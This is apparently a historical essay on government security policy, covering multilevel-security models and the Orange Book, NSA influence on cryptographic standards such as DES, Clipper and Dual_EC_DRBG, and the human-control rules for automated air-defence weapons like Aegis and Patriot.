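- **No read up.** A program may read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's: L(program) ≥ L(file).
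- **No write down.** A program that can read file A may write to file B only if B's level is at least as high as A's: L(B) ≥ L(A).

Suppose a user cleared to Secret opens a Secret report. During that session her programs have these rights:

| File | Read | Write |
|---|---|---|
| **Top Secret** | No | Yes, but only by adding text without seeing the file |
| **Secret** | Yes | Yes |
| **Confidential** | Yes | No |
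| **Unclassified** | Yes | No |

The ban on writing down protects against software that may be untrustworthy even when its user has a clearance. Suppose an enemy has tampered with a user's text editor so that it secretly copies whatever she opens into an Unclassified file. An accomplice with no clearance then reads the copy. The secret leaks even though nobody has read anything above their own level. Such software is called a Trojan horse, and the ban on writing down blocks the copying without anyone having to inspect the editor.

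These rules are mandatory, meaning that neither the user nor a file's owner can waive them. Most computers today rely mainly on discretionary controls, under which the owner decides who may open a file. A discretionary control would not stop the Trojan horse, because the editor runs with the user's permissions.

Bell and LaPadula also proved that a system that starts in a secure state stays secure if every change obeys the rules. "Secure" in the theorem means only that the system obeys the rules. The proof seemed to offer certainty because engineers would only have to check each type of change, not every possible attack. In 1985, however, John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary "System Z" that responds to any request by lowering every user and every file to the lowest security level. He argued that the theorem still holds for System Z, although everyone can then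 read everything. MacKenzie and Pottinger note that specialists disagree about whether this refutes the model.

Two practical problems mattered more. The first was that some programs have to break the rules to be useful. The software that manages printing, for example, must read Top Secret documents and also send Unclassified ones to the printer. Designers therefore exempted certain "trusted" programs, each of which then needed its own proof that it worked safely.

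The other problem was covert channels, ways of passing information that the model does not count as writing. Most systems stop anyone from changing a file while somebody else is reading it. A Trojan horse with access to secrets can therefore open and close an Unclassified file in a pattern, and an accomplice can read the pattern by noticing when his attempts to change the file fail. This is slow. At a hypothetical ten bits a second, a page of 2,000 characters (16,000 bits) would take about 27 minutes to send. Engineers found that they could not remove all such channels from a shared machine without badly slowing the machine, so they settled for reducing the speed of the channels.

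### The Orange Book

The Air Force planned to build a complete secure system by redesigning Multics, an operating system from MIT. Some of its senior officials believed industry would solve any problem worth solving, and the money ran out in 1976. Steve Walker, who moved from ARPA to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978, took a different approach, in which the government would publish security criteria, manufacturers would build products to meet them, and a government centre would grade the products.

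Walker wanted to put the centre in the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, told him, "I will never let that happen." The centre opened within the NSA in 1981, although Inman agreed that it would be more open with industry than the agency was about ciphers. Its criteria appeared in August 1983, and people called them the Orange Book after the colour of the cover. They became a Defense Department standard in 1985. Anybody could read them, so they were much more open than the Ware report had been.

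The classes, condensed here from the National Research Council's *The Orange Book* (1991), run from weakest to strongest:

| Class | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| **D** | None; the product failed to qualify for a higher class |
| **C1** | Users can protect their files from one another |
| **C2** | Individual logins and audit records make each user accountable |
| **B1** | Files carry security labels, and mandatory rules apply |
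| **B2** | Mandatory rules cover the whole system and follow a formal policy; designers address covert channels |
| **B3** | The security mechanism meets the requirements for a reference monitor |
| **A1** | The functions are the same as in B3, but mathematical methods verify the design |

Each class combines functions (what the security features do) with assurance (the evidence that they work). Some of the people involved preferred separate lists, so that buyers could choose what suited their application. Schell argued that procurement officers were experts in purchasing, not in comparing technical designs, and needed a single scale.

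Even A1 required proof only that a program's design followed the security policy, not that the finished program was correct. The computer scientists Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore called this a travesty of mathematical proof, because programmers might build something different from the design. Peter Neumann, who worked on secure systems at the research institute SRI, replied that manufacturers would be several versions ahead by the time anyone could prove a whole system correct, and that checking the design was the quickest way to find serious flaws. Both had a point. At the System Development Corporation, one early team wrote its program faster than its specification, then derived the specification from the program.

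### How evaluation worked

A manufacturer submitted a product, and a team from the government and its research contractors examined it at no charge. Products that passed went on an Evaluated Products List. Makers could advertise the listing, and procurement officers could cite it in their requirements.

The manufacturers had helped to develop the criteria and thought they knew what ratings to expect. An early draft had named a likely product for each class, including IBM's RACF security package for C2. But when RACF finished its evaluation in 1984, it received only C1, apparently because it did not ensure that new files were free of data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the computer too much. A competitor's package included it and earned C2.

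Other disputes arose from the wording. The final version left out the examples, and the people who applied the criteria had not written them. In 1988 one contributor to the evaluators' online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents for the lower classes, where the Orange Book required little. Manufacturers hired people to write them, and Lipner says the documents served to satisfy the evaluators rather than guide the programmers.

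Evaluation was also slow. One network security system spent five years in evaluation before it received an A1 rating in 1991. The National Research Council's *Criteria to Evaluate Computer and Network Security* (1991) noted that none of the computers rated so far included network software in the evaluated version, although many would be connected to networks. Connecting a rated computer to a network formally voided its rating. As late as 1996, the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to a machine with no network connection and its floppy drives disabled.

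### Few buyers for high security

The Orange Book was written with C2 as a starting point. Manufacturers were expected to add mandatory controls quickly and then move on to the higher classes, where the serious work lay. By 1990, Lipner reports, only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had passed at B2 or above, along with one secure network product at B2. Three products had passed at B1, and there had been 12 evaluations at C2.

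In the same year, Digital cancelled a security kernel designed for A1. The company had conceived the project in 1981 and had a working prototype by 1984, but outside testing did not begin in earnest until late 1989. By then the computer it ran on was slower and more expensive than Digital's newer ones, customers were moving from time-sharing to individual workstations, and the kernel did not support Ethernet, a common type of local network. Export controls would also have hindered sales, even to NATO allies.

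Lipner was the Digital manager who made the decision, so his explanation that there was no market is also a defence of his own judgement. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential buyers. But Honeywell's experience supports him. It sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP systems and never broke even. When its marketing staff studied a successor, they estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent compared with B3.

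Government buyers were part of the problem, because even an influential customer can impose a rule only if it is willing to go without products that break it. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which secure products took so long to develop and evaluate that they were expensive and out of date, so purchasers chose cheaper, newer ones, and low sales kept the price of secure products high. Officials would ask for strong security in a request for proposals and then waive the requirement. A procurement officer who wanted an ordinary computer could buy a less secure one.

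### What businesses wanted

The Orange Book assumed that commercial customers would also value mandatory controls. But most companies had no clearance system for the controls to enforce, and did not think they faced spies as determined as those who targeted the military. Many also saw the book as a statement of only defence requirements.

Banks took security seriously, but they worried more about someone changing an account than about someone reading it. Bell and LaPadula's two rules offer little protection against tampering. They would let a clerk with no clearance add a false entry to a Top Secret ledger, because they always allow information to move to a higher classification level.

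In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney proposed a security model based on commercial practice. They argued that businesses mainly needed to prevent fraud and error, and that accountants already had two good methods. The first, the "well-formed transaction", requires staff to change records only through approved procedures that keep the books consistent, as double-entry bookkeeping does. The second, "separation of duty", requires different people to order goods, confirm their arrival and approve the payment, so that stealing money this way requires an accomplice.

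A computer can enforce both without clearance levels, using a list of permitted combinations of user, program and data. A purchasing clerk might be allowed to run the ordering program on the file of orders, but not run the payment program or open either program's records in a text editor. The person who certifies that a program is correct is not allowed to use it.

The NSA's evaluation centre took the proposal seriously. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* lists the centre among the sponsors of a meeting held in response that October. But the centre did not change its ratings to match. The National Research Council warned in 1991 that a computer designed for Clark and Wilson's model might not qualify under the Orange Book, and that one that did qualify would get no credit for the extra protection.

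### Military users had trouble too

Mandatory controls caused problems for military users as well as businesses. In the Naval Research Laboratory's Military Message Experiment, which tested secure electronic mail, a system based on Bell and LaPadula's model proved almost unusable, according to Lipner, and was hard to operate securely. For example, an officer with a Secret message open may want to answer an Unclassified one, but the model forbids the reply because it bans writing to a lower classification level. Exempting the mail program from this rule makes it usable but removes the model's security guarantee.

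An earlier warning came from ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system from the System Development Corporation that the Pentagon used during the Vietnam War. It gave each new file the highest classification of anything the user had opened in that session, and limited access to people who were entitled to see all of those files. Schaefer, who often travelled to the Pentagon to help its users, recalls that people would save a file and find that they could not open it again, or that nobody else could.

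Mandatory controls did work in some places. Lipner mentions informal reports that they were useful at an Air Force data centre in the Pentagon, where programmers with Secret clearances wrote models for analysts to run on Top Secret data. This arrangement was stable, and information mostly needed to flow one way. Email is neither stable nor mostly one-way, in the armed forces or anywhere else. So the kind of work seems to have mattered at least as much as the kind of organisation.

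### The controls that spread

The lower end of the Orange Book did better. A government policy of 1987, with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems. Most large manufacturers then had their standard operating systems evaluated, and it became hard for a government customer to buy one that had not passed. There had been 20 evaluations by the end of 1990. By the end of 1998 there had been 76, including repeat evaluations of new versions:

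| Class | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|
| **C1** | 1 |
| **C2** | 32 |
| **B1** | 28 |
| **B2, B3 and A1** | 15 |

Individual logins, file permissions and audit records are now ordinary features of commercial software. Lipner thinks it is an open question whether manufacturers would have added them without the policy. The 1982 draft gives some reason to think they would have, because it already named commercial packages as examples of C2. If so, the policy may have sped up and standardised a change already under way. It succeeded where manufacturers already had most of the features the government wanted, and where government sales justified the small cost of adding the rest.

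### The Common Criteria and outside vulnerability finders

The NSA's centre evaluated only American products, which encouraged other countries to set up their own schemes. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom agreed on joint criteria that graded functions and assurance separately. A simple device could then earn a high grade for assurance, which was impossible on the Orange Book's single scale. But American manufacturers now had to have their products evaluated twice to sell them on both sides of the Atlantic. At the end of the 1990s an international standard, the Common Criteria, replaced both the Orange Book and the European scheme. By 2014, 17 countries evaluated products under it and another nine accepted the results.

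The new standard made trade easier but still relied on design documents. In the late 1990s a different source of evidence emerged, as a new industry began looking for flaws in commercial software and demonstrating them. This industry had some precedents in military work. Anderson had publicly said that a Honeywell operating system had major flaws a programmer could exploit, and later in the 1970s university researchers documented break-ins to commercial versions of the Unix operating system. The National Research Council had also recommended in 1991 that products keep improving after release, through a system for reporting incidents and fixing the flaws they revealed.

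Unlike the tiger teams, the new vulnerability finders did not need a government contract or a manufacturer's request. Publishing a flaw can help attackers as well as defenders, a concern that has since led AI developers to restrict some models with hacking ability. But customers could also see from the published flaws how finished products held up under attack, and Lipner writes that products that had passed evaluation did no better than the rest.

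Lipner is not a neutral judge of this either, since he later created Microsoft's programme for developing secure software, but the evaluators reached a similar conclusion. Some national schemes began to question the Common Criteria process as early as 2005. They eventually decided that detailed examinations based on design documents brought no benefit, and moved to narrower tests of specified features. In 2014 the American scheme, the successor to the NSA's centre, announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

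## Cryptography from state secret to public standard

The NSA was less open about ciphers than about computers because it had two conflicting jobs. It protected the American government's messages, which required strong ciphers, and it read foreign messages, which was easier if other people's ciphers were weak. Until the 1970s this conflict mattered little to outsiders, since governments did nearly all the serious research on cryptography and were its main users. Then banks and computer companies began to need encryption, and the NSA, which knew the most about it, had a reason to give them bad advice.

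### Two discoveries of public keys

With an ordinary cipher, the sender and the recipient must already share a secret key, so an army has to deliver keys safely to every unit. In the 1960s James Ellis, who worked on communications security at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, assumed like everyone else that this was unavoidable. He recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report, which proposed that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only a jumble, but the recipient could subtract the noise he had added. The sender would need no secret, because the recipient would help to hide the message.

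In January 1970 Ellis proved that encrypted messages could in principle work in a similar way, using imaginary look-up tables far too large to build. In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks proposed a practical method. With absurdly small numbers, it works like this:

1. The recipient picks two prime numbers, 5 and 7, and keeps them secret. He sends out their product, 35.
2. The sender's message is the number 2. She raises it to the 35th power, divides by 35 and sends the remainder, 18.
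3. The recipient raises 18 to the 5th power and divides by 7. The remainder is 2, the original message.

The recipient needs the primes to work out which power to use in the last step. That power, multiplied by one prime, must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by the other prime minus one. Here the power is 5, because 5 × 5 = 25, which leaves 1 when divided by 6. It is easy to split 35 into its factors, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to split the product of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long. The recipient can therefore share the product openly, and it is now called a public key.

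Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens. Suppose both know the numbers 3 and 17. One person secretly chooses 6, raises 3 to the 6th power, divides by 17 and sends the remainder, 15. The other secretly chooses 7 and, by the same steps, sends 11. The first then raises 11 to the 6th power, and the second raises 15 to the 7th. Both divide by 17 and get the same remainder, 8, which is their key. The eavesdropper has seen 3, 17, 15 and 11, but if the numbers are large enough, she has no practical way to find the key.

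The NSA knew of this work, but the public did not. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed the general idea at a conference in June 1976, and that November they published the method Williamson had found. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT followed in 1977 with RSA, of which Cocks's method is a special case. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's history centre, describes an internal memorandum of October 1976 that concluded the idea was no longer secret. When Diffie asked Ellis in 1982 how he had invented the method, Ellis replied, "That is what you did." GCHQ did not disclose its part until December 1997, a month after Ellis died.

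Ellis defended the secrecy by writing that most scientists gain by publishing, but a cipher is most valuable when adversaries know as little as possible about it. That argument is reasonable for the years before 1976. After that, any adversary could find the method in a library, so the secrecy could have protected little more than the fact that Britain had discovered it first.

Secrecy may also have limited what the inventors saw in their own idea. Schneier argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ missed two of its main uses, key management and digital signatures, because military communications did not raise the same problems as business ones. He seems to be wrong about key management, since the difficulty of managing keys was Ellis's starting point. His argument is stronger for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who wrote a message. Signatures matter a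 great deal to strangers doing business, and Ellis's history does not mention them.

Ellis also declined to discuss applications, so the earliest users of public-key cryptography on record are civilians. GCHQ may have deployed it before them, or may never have used it in those years.

### Attempts to control research

The NSA tried to keep civilian research on cryptography from spreading, but Leung describes how most of its attempts failed when somebody objected. In 1977 the agency told the National Science Foundation that federal law gave the NSA exclusive control of cryptography research. It backed down when a foundation official challenged the claim, and settled for reviewing grant proposals. The same year an NSA employee warned the organisers of an academic conference that papers on encryption might break export law, but the conference went ahead. In 1978 the agency tried to impose secrecy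 on two inventors' patent applications and withdrew both orders after public protests.

A milder scheme worked better. In the early 1980s many academics agreed to show the NSA their papers before publication, and the agency reportedly suggested changes to fewer than 10 per cent of them. But when the agency asked Xerox to suppress a paper by the company's researcher Ralph Merkle, a reviewer leaked it online.

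The NSA's worries were realistic. Robert Kibler, one of its mathematicians, predicted in 1979 that the agency's technical advantage would shrink as others discovered and spread what only the agencies had known. But the NSA had no good way to stop this, because it did not employ the researchers and could not classify ideas that other people had already had.

### The Data Encryption Standard

The first public American encryption standard began as an IBM cipher called Lucifer. IBM submitted it to the National Bureau of Standards, later renamed NIST, which wanted a cipher for businesses and for unclassified government data. The NSA examined Lucifer and pressed for changes. The version that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977 had a 56-bit key, less than half the length of Lucifer's, and different "S-boxes", tables that replace small groups of bits with others. Anyone could read the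 algorithm, but neither IBM nor the NSA would explain how they had chosen the tables.

Many people suspected that the NSA had weakened DES so that the agency could break it. Their worry about the key's length was justified. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, about 72 quadrillion, and each bit removed halves the work of trying them all. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke DES by trying keys on a machine that cost less than $250,000. The NSA could presumably have afforded such a machine much earlier.

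Later evidence suggests that the new tables strengthened DES, although Leung counts them as part of the weakening. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir described differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for patterns in how the results differ. DES resisted this attack unusually well, and even small changes to its tables could make it much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained that the team had known of the attack by 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept quiet because an explanation would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers.

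So the suspected tables were sound, and the real weakness was printed openly in the standard. The NSA had a serious reason for its silence, but the silence also did harm. Leung reports that the controversy discouraged many companies from adopting DES. Designers elsewhere also kept producing ciphers vulnerable to an attack the NSA and IBM already understood.

In the 1980s the NSA turned against DES and proposed replacing it with classified algorithms in tamper-proof chips, available only to approved organisations. Companies suspected that the NSA could read anything the chips encrypted, and banks had already spent heavily on DES. The Bureau of Standards renewed DES in 1988 despite the NSA's objections.

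### Export controls and the Clipper chip

The NSA had more power over products than over papers, because American companies needed a government licence to sell strong encryption abroad. They often could not find out in advance whether a product would qualify. The reasons for a refusal were often classified, and companies had no right of appeal. Many therefore made a single version, weak enough to export, and sold it at home as well. The policy was meant to help the government read foreign messages, but it also left American customers with worse protection.

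Export controls also became less effective as foreign companies entered the market. A trade association counted 210 encryption products made outside the United States in the early 1990s, against 288 made inside it. Some American companies supplied strong encryption through foreign subsidiaries. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, which spread around the world. The US government investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996.

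The Clinton administration proposed a compromise in April 1993. Telephones would contain a "Clipper chip" with a cipher much stronger than DES, but a copy of each chip's key would be held in escrow so that police with legal authority could listen. The scheme was voluntary, and the government offered to relax export controls on products that used the chip. An outside panel confirmed that the cipher was strong. Clipper was arguably an improvement for customers who worried about criminals or foreign spies but not about the American government.

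Of 320 public comments on the escrow scheme, all but two were negative, and the critics included the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Companies doubted that any foreign buyer would want a telephone that American police could tap. Civil liberties groups feared that the scheme would become compulsory, and FBI files released in 1995 showed that the bureau intended to move toward making it so. Researchers at AT&T, which was making the telephones, found that users could easily bypass the escrow mechanism and keep the strong encryption.

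The Justice Department agreed to buy 9,000 Clipper devices to start the market, and other customers bought fewer than 8,000. Unlike the Air Force with Minuteman, the government was one customer among many, and it wanted the others to pay for a feature that mainly benefited the police. A second version, in which private companies would hold the keys, did little better after 1996.

The administration relaxed export controls in 1998 and freed most retail products from them in January 2000. Leung concludes that the companies, which wanted to sell strong encryption worldwide, had largely won. Researchers, who wanted to publish, had also done well. Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish an encryption program and won in a district court, then again on appeal, where the judges treated the restrictions as a free speech issue. The security agencies had wanted to keep strong encryption from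 adversaries but got only a delay. The FBI thought the controls may well have slowed the spread of encryption.

Leung also shows that the state had conflicting aims. Several members of Congress fought the controls, and the NSA itself needed good commercial products to protect American networks. Some companies opposed the government, but others, usually those less well known to the public, worked with it throughout.

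### The competition for AES

NIST chose the successor to DES much more openly. In 1997 it invited anyone to submit a cipher, provided they published the full design and explained their choices. Fifteen candidates from several countries qualified. Their designers and other cryptographers spent the next few years trying to break the ciphers, and NIST held public conferences on the results. The NSA was one reviewer among many. In 2000 NIST picked one of five finalists, a design by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001.

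Two years later the U.S. government approved AES for classified information. An American agency that had once tried to keep strong ciphers from foreigners now relied on a foreign civilian cipher. This is a clear case of spin-on, and the government adopted the practice of open review along with the cipher.

Open review has continued since then. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack, found with the company's AI model, on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. It also describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Neither attack affects systems in use. Open review exposed HAWK's weakness before anyone depended on the scheme, which is the main practical argument for publishing a design early.

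### A back door in a random number generator

Encryption keys must be unpredictable, so software makes them with a random number generator. In 2006 NIST approved several designs, including one from the NSA called Dual_EC_DRBG. It relied on an elliptic curve, a set of points that software can easily "multiply" by a whole number, though working backwards from the result to the number is impractical.

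The standard supplied two points, P and Q, without explaining where they came from. The generator holds a secret number, s. It outputs most of the digits of the point sQ, then uses sP to make its next secret number. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number e such that P = eQ. Then:

e × (sQ) = s × (eQ) = sP

Someone who knows e can fill in the few missing digits by trial, multiply the visible output by e and get the generator's next secret number. They can then predict every "random" number that follows. Nobody else can do this, because finding e from P and Q means reversing a multiplication, which is impractical for these numbers.

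Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out the possibility in August 2007. NIST replied that there was no evidence that anyone had the secret number. In 2013, documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. Reuters then reported that the NSA had arranged to pay the company RSA $10 million to make the generator a default in its products. NIST withdrew the design.

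The NSA's influence on the DES tables protected users from an attack that the public did not yet know about, whereas its generator exposed them to one that only the agency could carry out. Because the generator was published, outsiders found the problem within about a year of NIST's approval. But it stayed in the standard for another six years, so publishing a rule is of limited use if nobody with authority acts on what readers find.

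### The unexplained seeds

Dual_EC_DRBG also cast doubt on a set of elliptic curves that NIST had published in 2000 for digital signatures, which became some of the most widely used in the world. The designers derived one coefficient of each prime-field curve by putting an arbitrary number, called a seed, through a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably. This was meant to show that nobody had chosen the coefficient maliciously. But the NSA had supplied the seeds without explanation, and it could have tried many until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about.

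*How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) analysed this kind of sabotage as a game in which a dishonest authority needs a weak curve and a justification for it that the public will accept. The paper estimated how difficult cheating would be and did not try to establish who had cheated. In *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (2015), Koblitz and Menezes doubted that the NSA had cheated, because they thought it implausible that the agency had known in the 1990s of a weakness that outside experts had still not found more than fifteen years later. In 2017, Bernstein and his colleague Tanja Lange suggested to them how a search through about 2⁷⁰ seeds might have found a curve in a hypothetical weak class.

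According to the best available account, Jerry Solinas of the NSA made the seeds from a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and then forgot the wording. After Solinas died in 2023, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda and some friends offered $12,288 to anyone who could recover the phrase.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), published in October, traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, not to any such phrase. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote his own version of the procedure and got the same seeds. The P-256 seed, for example, comes from starting the generator at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. About half of the seeds that should have qualified are missing from the published list, and he found no good explanation.

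The NSA probably had too few curves to choose from to plant a back door. Valsorda supposes that the agency could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so it would have had about a billion choices (2³⁰). The search that Bernstein and Lange described needed about a trillion times as many.

The missing explanation still did some harm. Valsorda writes that the speculation damaged confidence in sound cryptography, and that conspiracy theories appealed especially to non-specialists. But the harm seems to have been limited, because he also reports that practitioners had no serious concerns even before the discovery, and Anthropic notes that most researchers already trusted the curves.

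The seeds may not have been a deliberate secret. Explaining them would have given away nothing, unlike explaining the DES tables, which would have revealed an attack. It seems nobody kept a record, and the people involved misremembered. A note of the program and its starting times would have let anyone check the curves from the beginning. Some sceptics would still have said that the NSA had picked a convenient second to start the program, but they would have had far fewer possibilities to worry about.

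The agency's conduct made the poor record-keeping more damaging. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that cryptographers had grounds for suspicion because the NSA did put a back door in Dual_EC_DRBG. To outsiders, the DES tables, the generator's two points and the curve seeds all looked like unexplained numbers from the same source. Only the generator's points hid a back door, but once people knew about it, they had reason to doubt the other numbers too.

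Valsorda now recommends the NIST curves over Curve25519, a popular alternative that Bernstein designed. The advice may not matter for long, since the industry is preparing to replace elliptic-curve signatures with ones that can withstand quantum computers.

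## Automated air-defence weapons and the rule on human judgment

Automated air defence never had a civilian market, unlike encryption, which the NSA lost control of because banks and software companies needed it too. Armed forces paid for these weapons, deployed them first and are still almost their only users, so their history shows what rules a military writes when it has no civilian customers to satisfy. The United States wrote and published such rules, but not until 32 years after the first of these weapons went to sea.

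### Seconds to decide

Mines had long exploded without anyone choosing the moment, but air defence was one of the first areas where armed forces let a computer select and fire at a moving target. They did so mainly because people react too slowly.

Suppose a ship's radar stands 20 metres above the water and a missile approaches 5 metres above it. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, it will hit the ship about 90 seconds later. A gun with a range of 1.5 kilometres can destroy it only in the last five seconds. If several missiles arrive together, a crew that discusses each one will probably lose the ship.

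Automating defence against anti-ship missiles also seemed fairly safe, because the missiles have nobody on board and fly in recognisable ways, and the open sea has few bystanders. This reasoning fails when airliners or friendly aircraft are nearby.

Holding fire can also be dangerous. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship had an automatic gun, but the crew had left it on standby.

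### From detection to firing

That gun was a Phalanx, which the U.S. Navy first put into service in 1980. It works in five steps:

1. A search radar detects an approaching object.
2. A computer uses the object's speed and course to judge whether it threatens the ship.
3. A second radar tracks the object and the gun aims at it.
4. The gun fires. The radar follows the bullets as well as the target, and the computer corrects the aim.
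5. The computer judges whether the target is still a threat and looks for the next one.

In automatic mode, these steps require no human action, although an operator can order the gun to hold fire. In manual mode, the gun stops after step 3 until someone presses the firing button.

Aegis, which entered service on a Navy cruiser in 1983, combines a powerful radar with computers and long-range missiles. Its crew can write rules in advance, such as treating anything as hostile if it approaches from a given direction, above a given speed and without a friendly identification signal. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes the system's four modes in his book *Army of None* (2018). In three, a person must act before a missile leaves the ship. In the fourth, Auto-Special, Aegis fires at anything that meets the rules unless someone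 stops it.

The Army's Patriot missile system followed in the mid-1980s. Its software classifies each object on radar by how it flies and whether it answers an electronic identification request. The types include aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. An object's type affects how urgently the crew must respond.

| Weapon and mode | Before firing | During the engagement |
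|---|---|---|
| **Phalanx, manual** | Operator presses the button | Operator can cease fire |
| **Phalanx, automatic** | No action needed | Operator can order hold fire |
| **Aegis, manual to Auto-SM** | Crew member approves the launch | Crew can intervene |
| **Aegis, Auto-Special** | No action needed once the rules are active | Crew can stop the engagement |
| **Patriot, semi-automatic** | Operator approves the launch | Operator can intervene |
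| **Patriot, automatic** | No action needed | Operator can order hold fire |

People make other decisions earlier, when they switch the weapon on, choose its mode and set its rules. The main dispute about American policy later became how much those decisions should count as human judgment.

### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. Seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

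Aegis did not make this decision. Captain Will Rogers authorised the launch. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that he had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. It compared the ship's recorded data with what the crew had reported to one another:

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
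| **Altitude** | Climbing, above 12,000 feet | Descending towards the ship |
| **Speed** | Steady, about 380 knots | Increasing |
| **Identification signal** | Civilian | Military, of a kind linked to F-14 fighters |

The radar data were correct, but the displays made them hard to use. The large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from a small panel and compare successive numbers to see whether the aircraft was rising or falling. The military signal may also have been real, because an operator had apparently left his identification equipment pointed at Bandar Abbas, where it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

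Fogarty's team attributed most of the error to stress and expectation. Someone had announced early on that the aircraft was an F-14, and the crew then interpreted new information as confirming it. The commander of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate, saw the same aircraft and concluded that it was not a threat.

A person made the decision to fire while the ship's computers held correct data, and 290 people died. Requiring a human to approve each launch would not have prevented this. Better displays, which the investigation recommended, might have. The Navy released a censored version of the report within two months, so outsiders could study the design problem, but it omitted that the ship had been in Iranian waters when it fired.

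### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003, by contrast, the computers were wrong and the crews trusted them. On 23 March, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery's radar.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. The Tornado did not answer the identification request, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery lacked its full communications equipment, so the crew could not easily check with anyone who had a wider view. Their training had covered generic threats but included little on how to recognise a false alarm. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

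The next day an American F-16 pilot, believing an enemy radar had locked on to him, fired at and damaged a Patriot radar. On 2 April Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a U.S. Navy F/A-18. This time the software had reported a ballistic missile. In Scharre's account, an officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution but did not order anyone to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

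The Defense Science Board, which had also published the Ware report on computer security, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft worked poorly, that batteries could not get data from other sensors, and that crews had learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks. It recommended giving operators more control.

Even a very accurate classifier can be dangerous when missile attacks are rare, as they were in Iraq. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, apparently all successfully. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of the alarms would have been friendly aircraft. This error rate is invented, and several batteries could see the same flight,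 giving the software more chances to misidentify it.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since its early years, studied the crews' role in the shootdowns. Classification errors had appeared in earlier tests, but the Army had neither fully corrected them nor taught crews to expect them. Crews trained largely through routine drills. Operators mostly watched a machine that usually worked well, and people are bad at staying alert while doing that. Hawley argued that if a crew lacks the skill to question an automated weapon, the weapon is fully automatic in practice, whatever mode it is in. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he still thought the Army had done too little about training.

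### What the Pentagon's rule requires

Neither disaster led quickly to a general rule. Engineers worked on displays and software, and the services changed some training, much as aircraft makers correct the cause of a crash. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed a general rule, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. Concern about future weapons shaped the directive as much as the old accidents did.

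The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon, such as Phalanx in automatic mode, is an autonomous weapon that a person can watch and stop.

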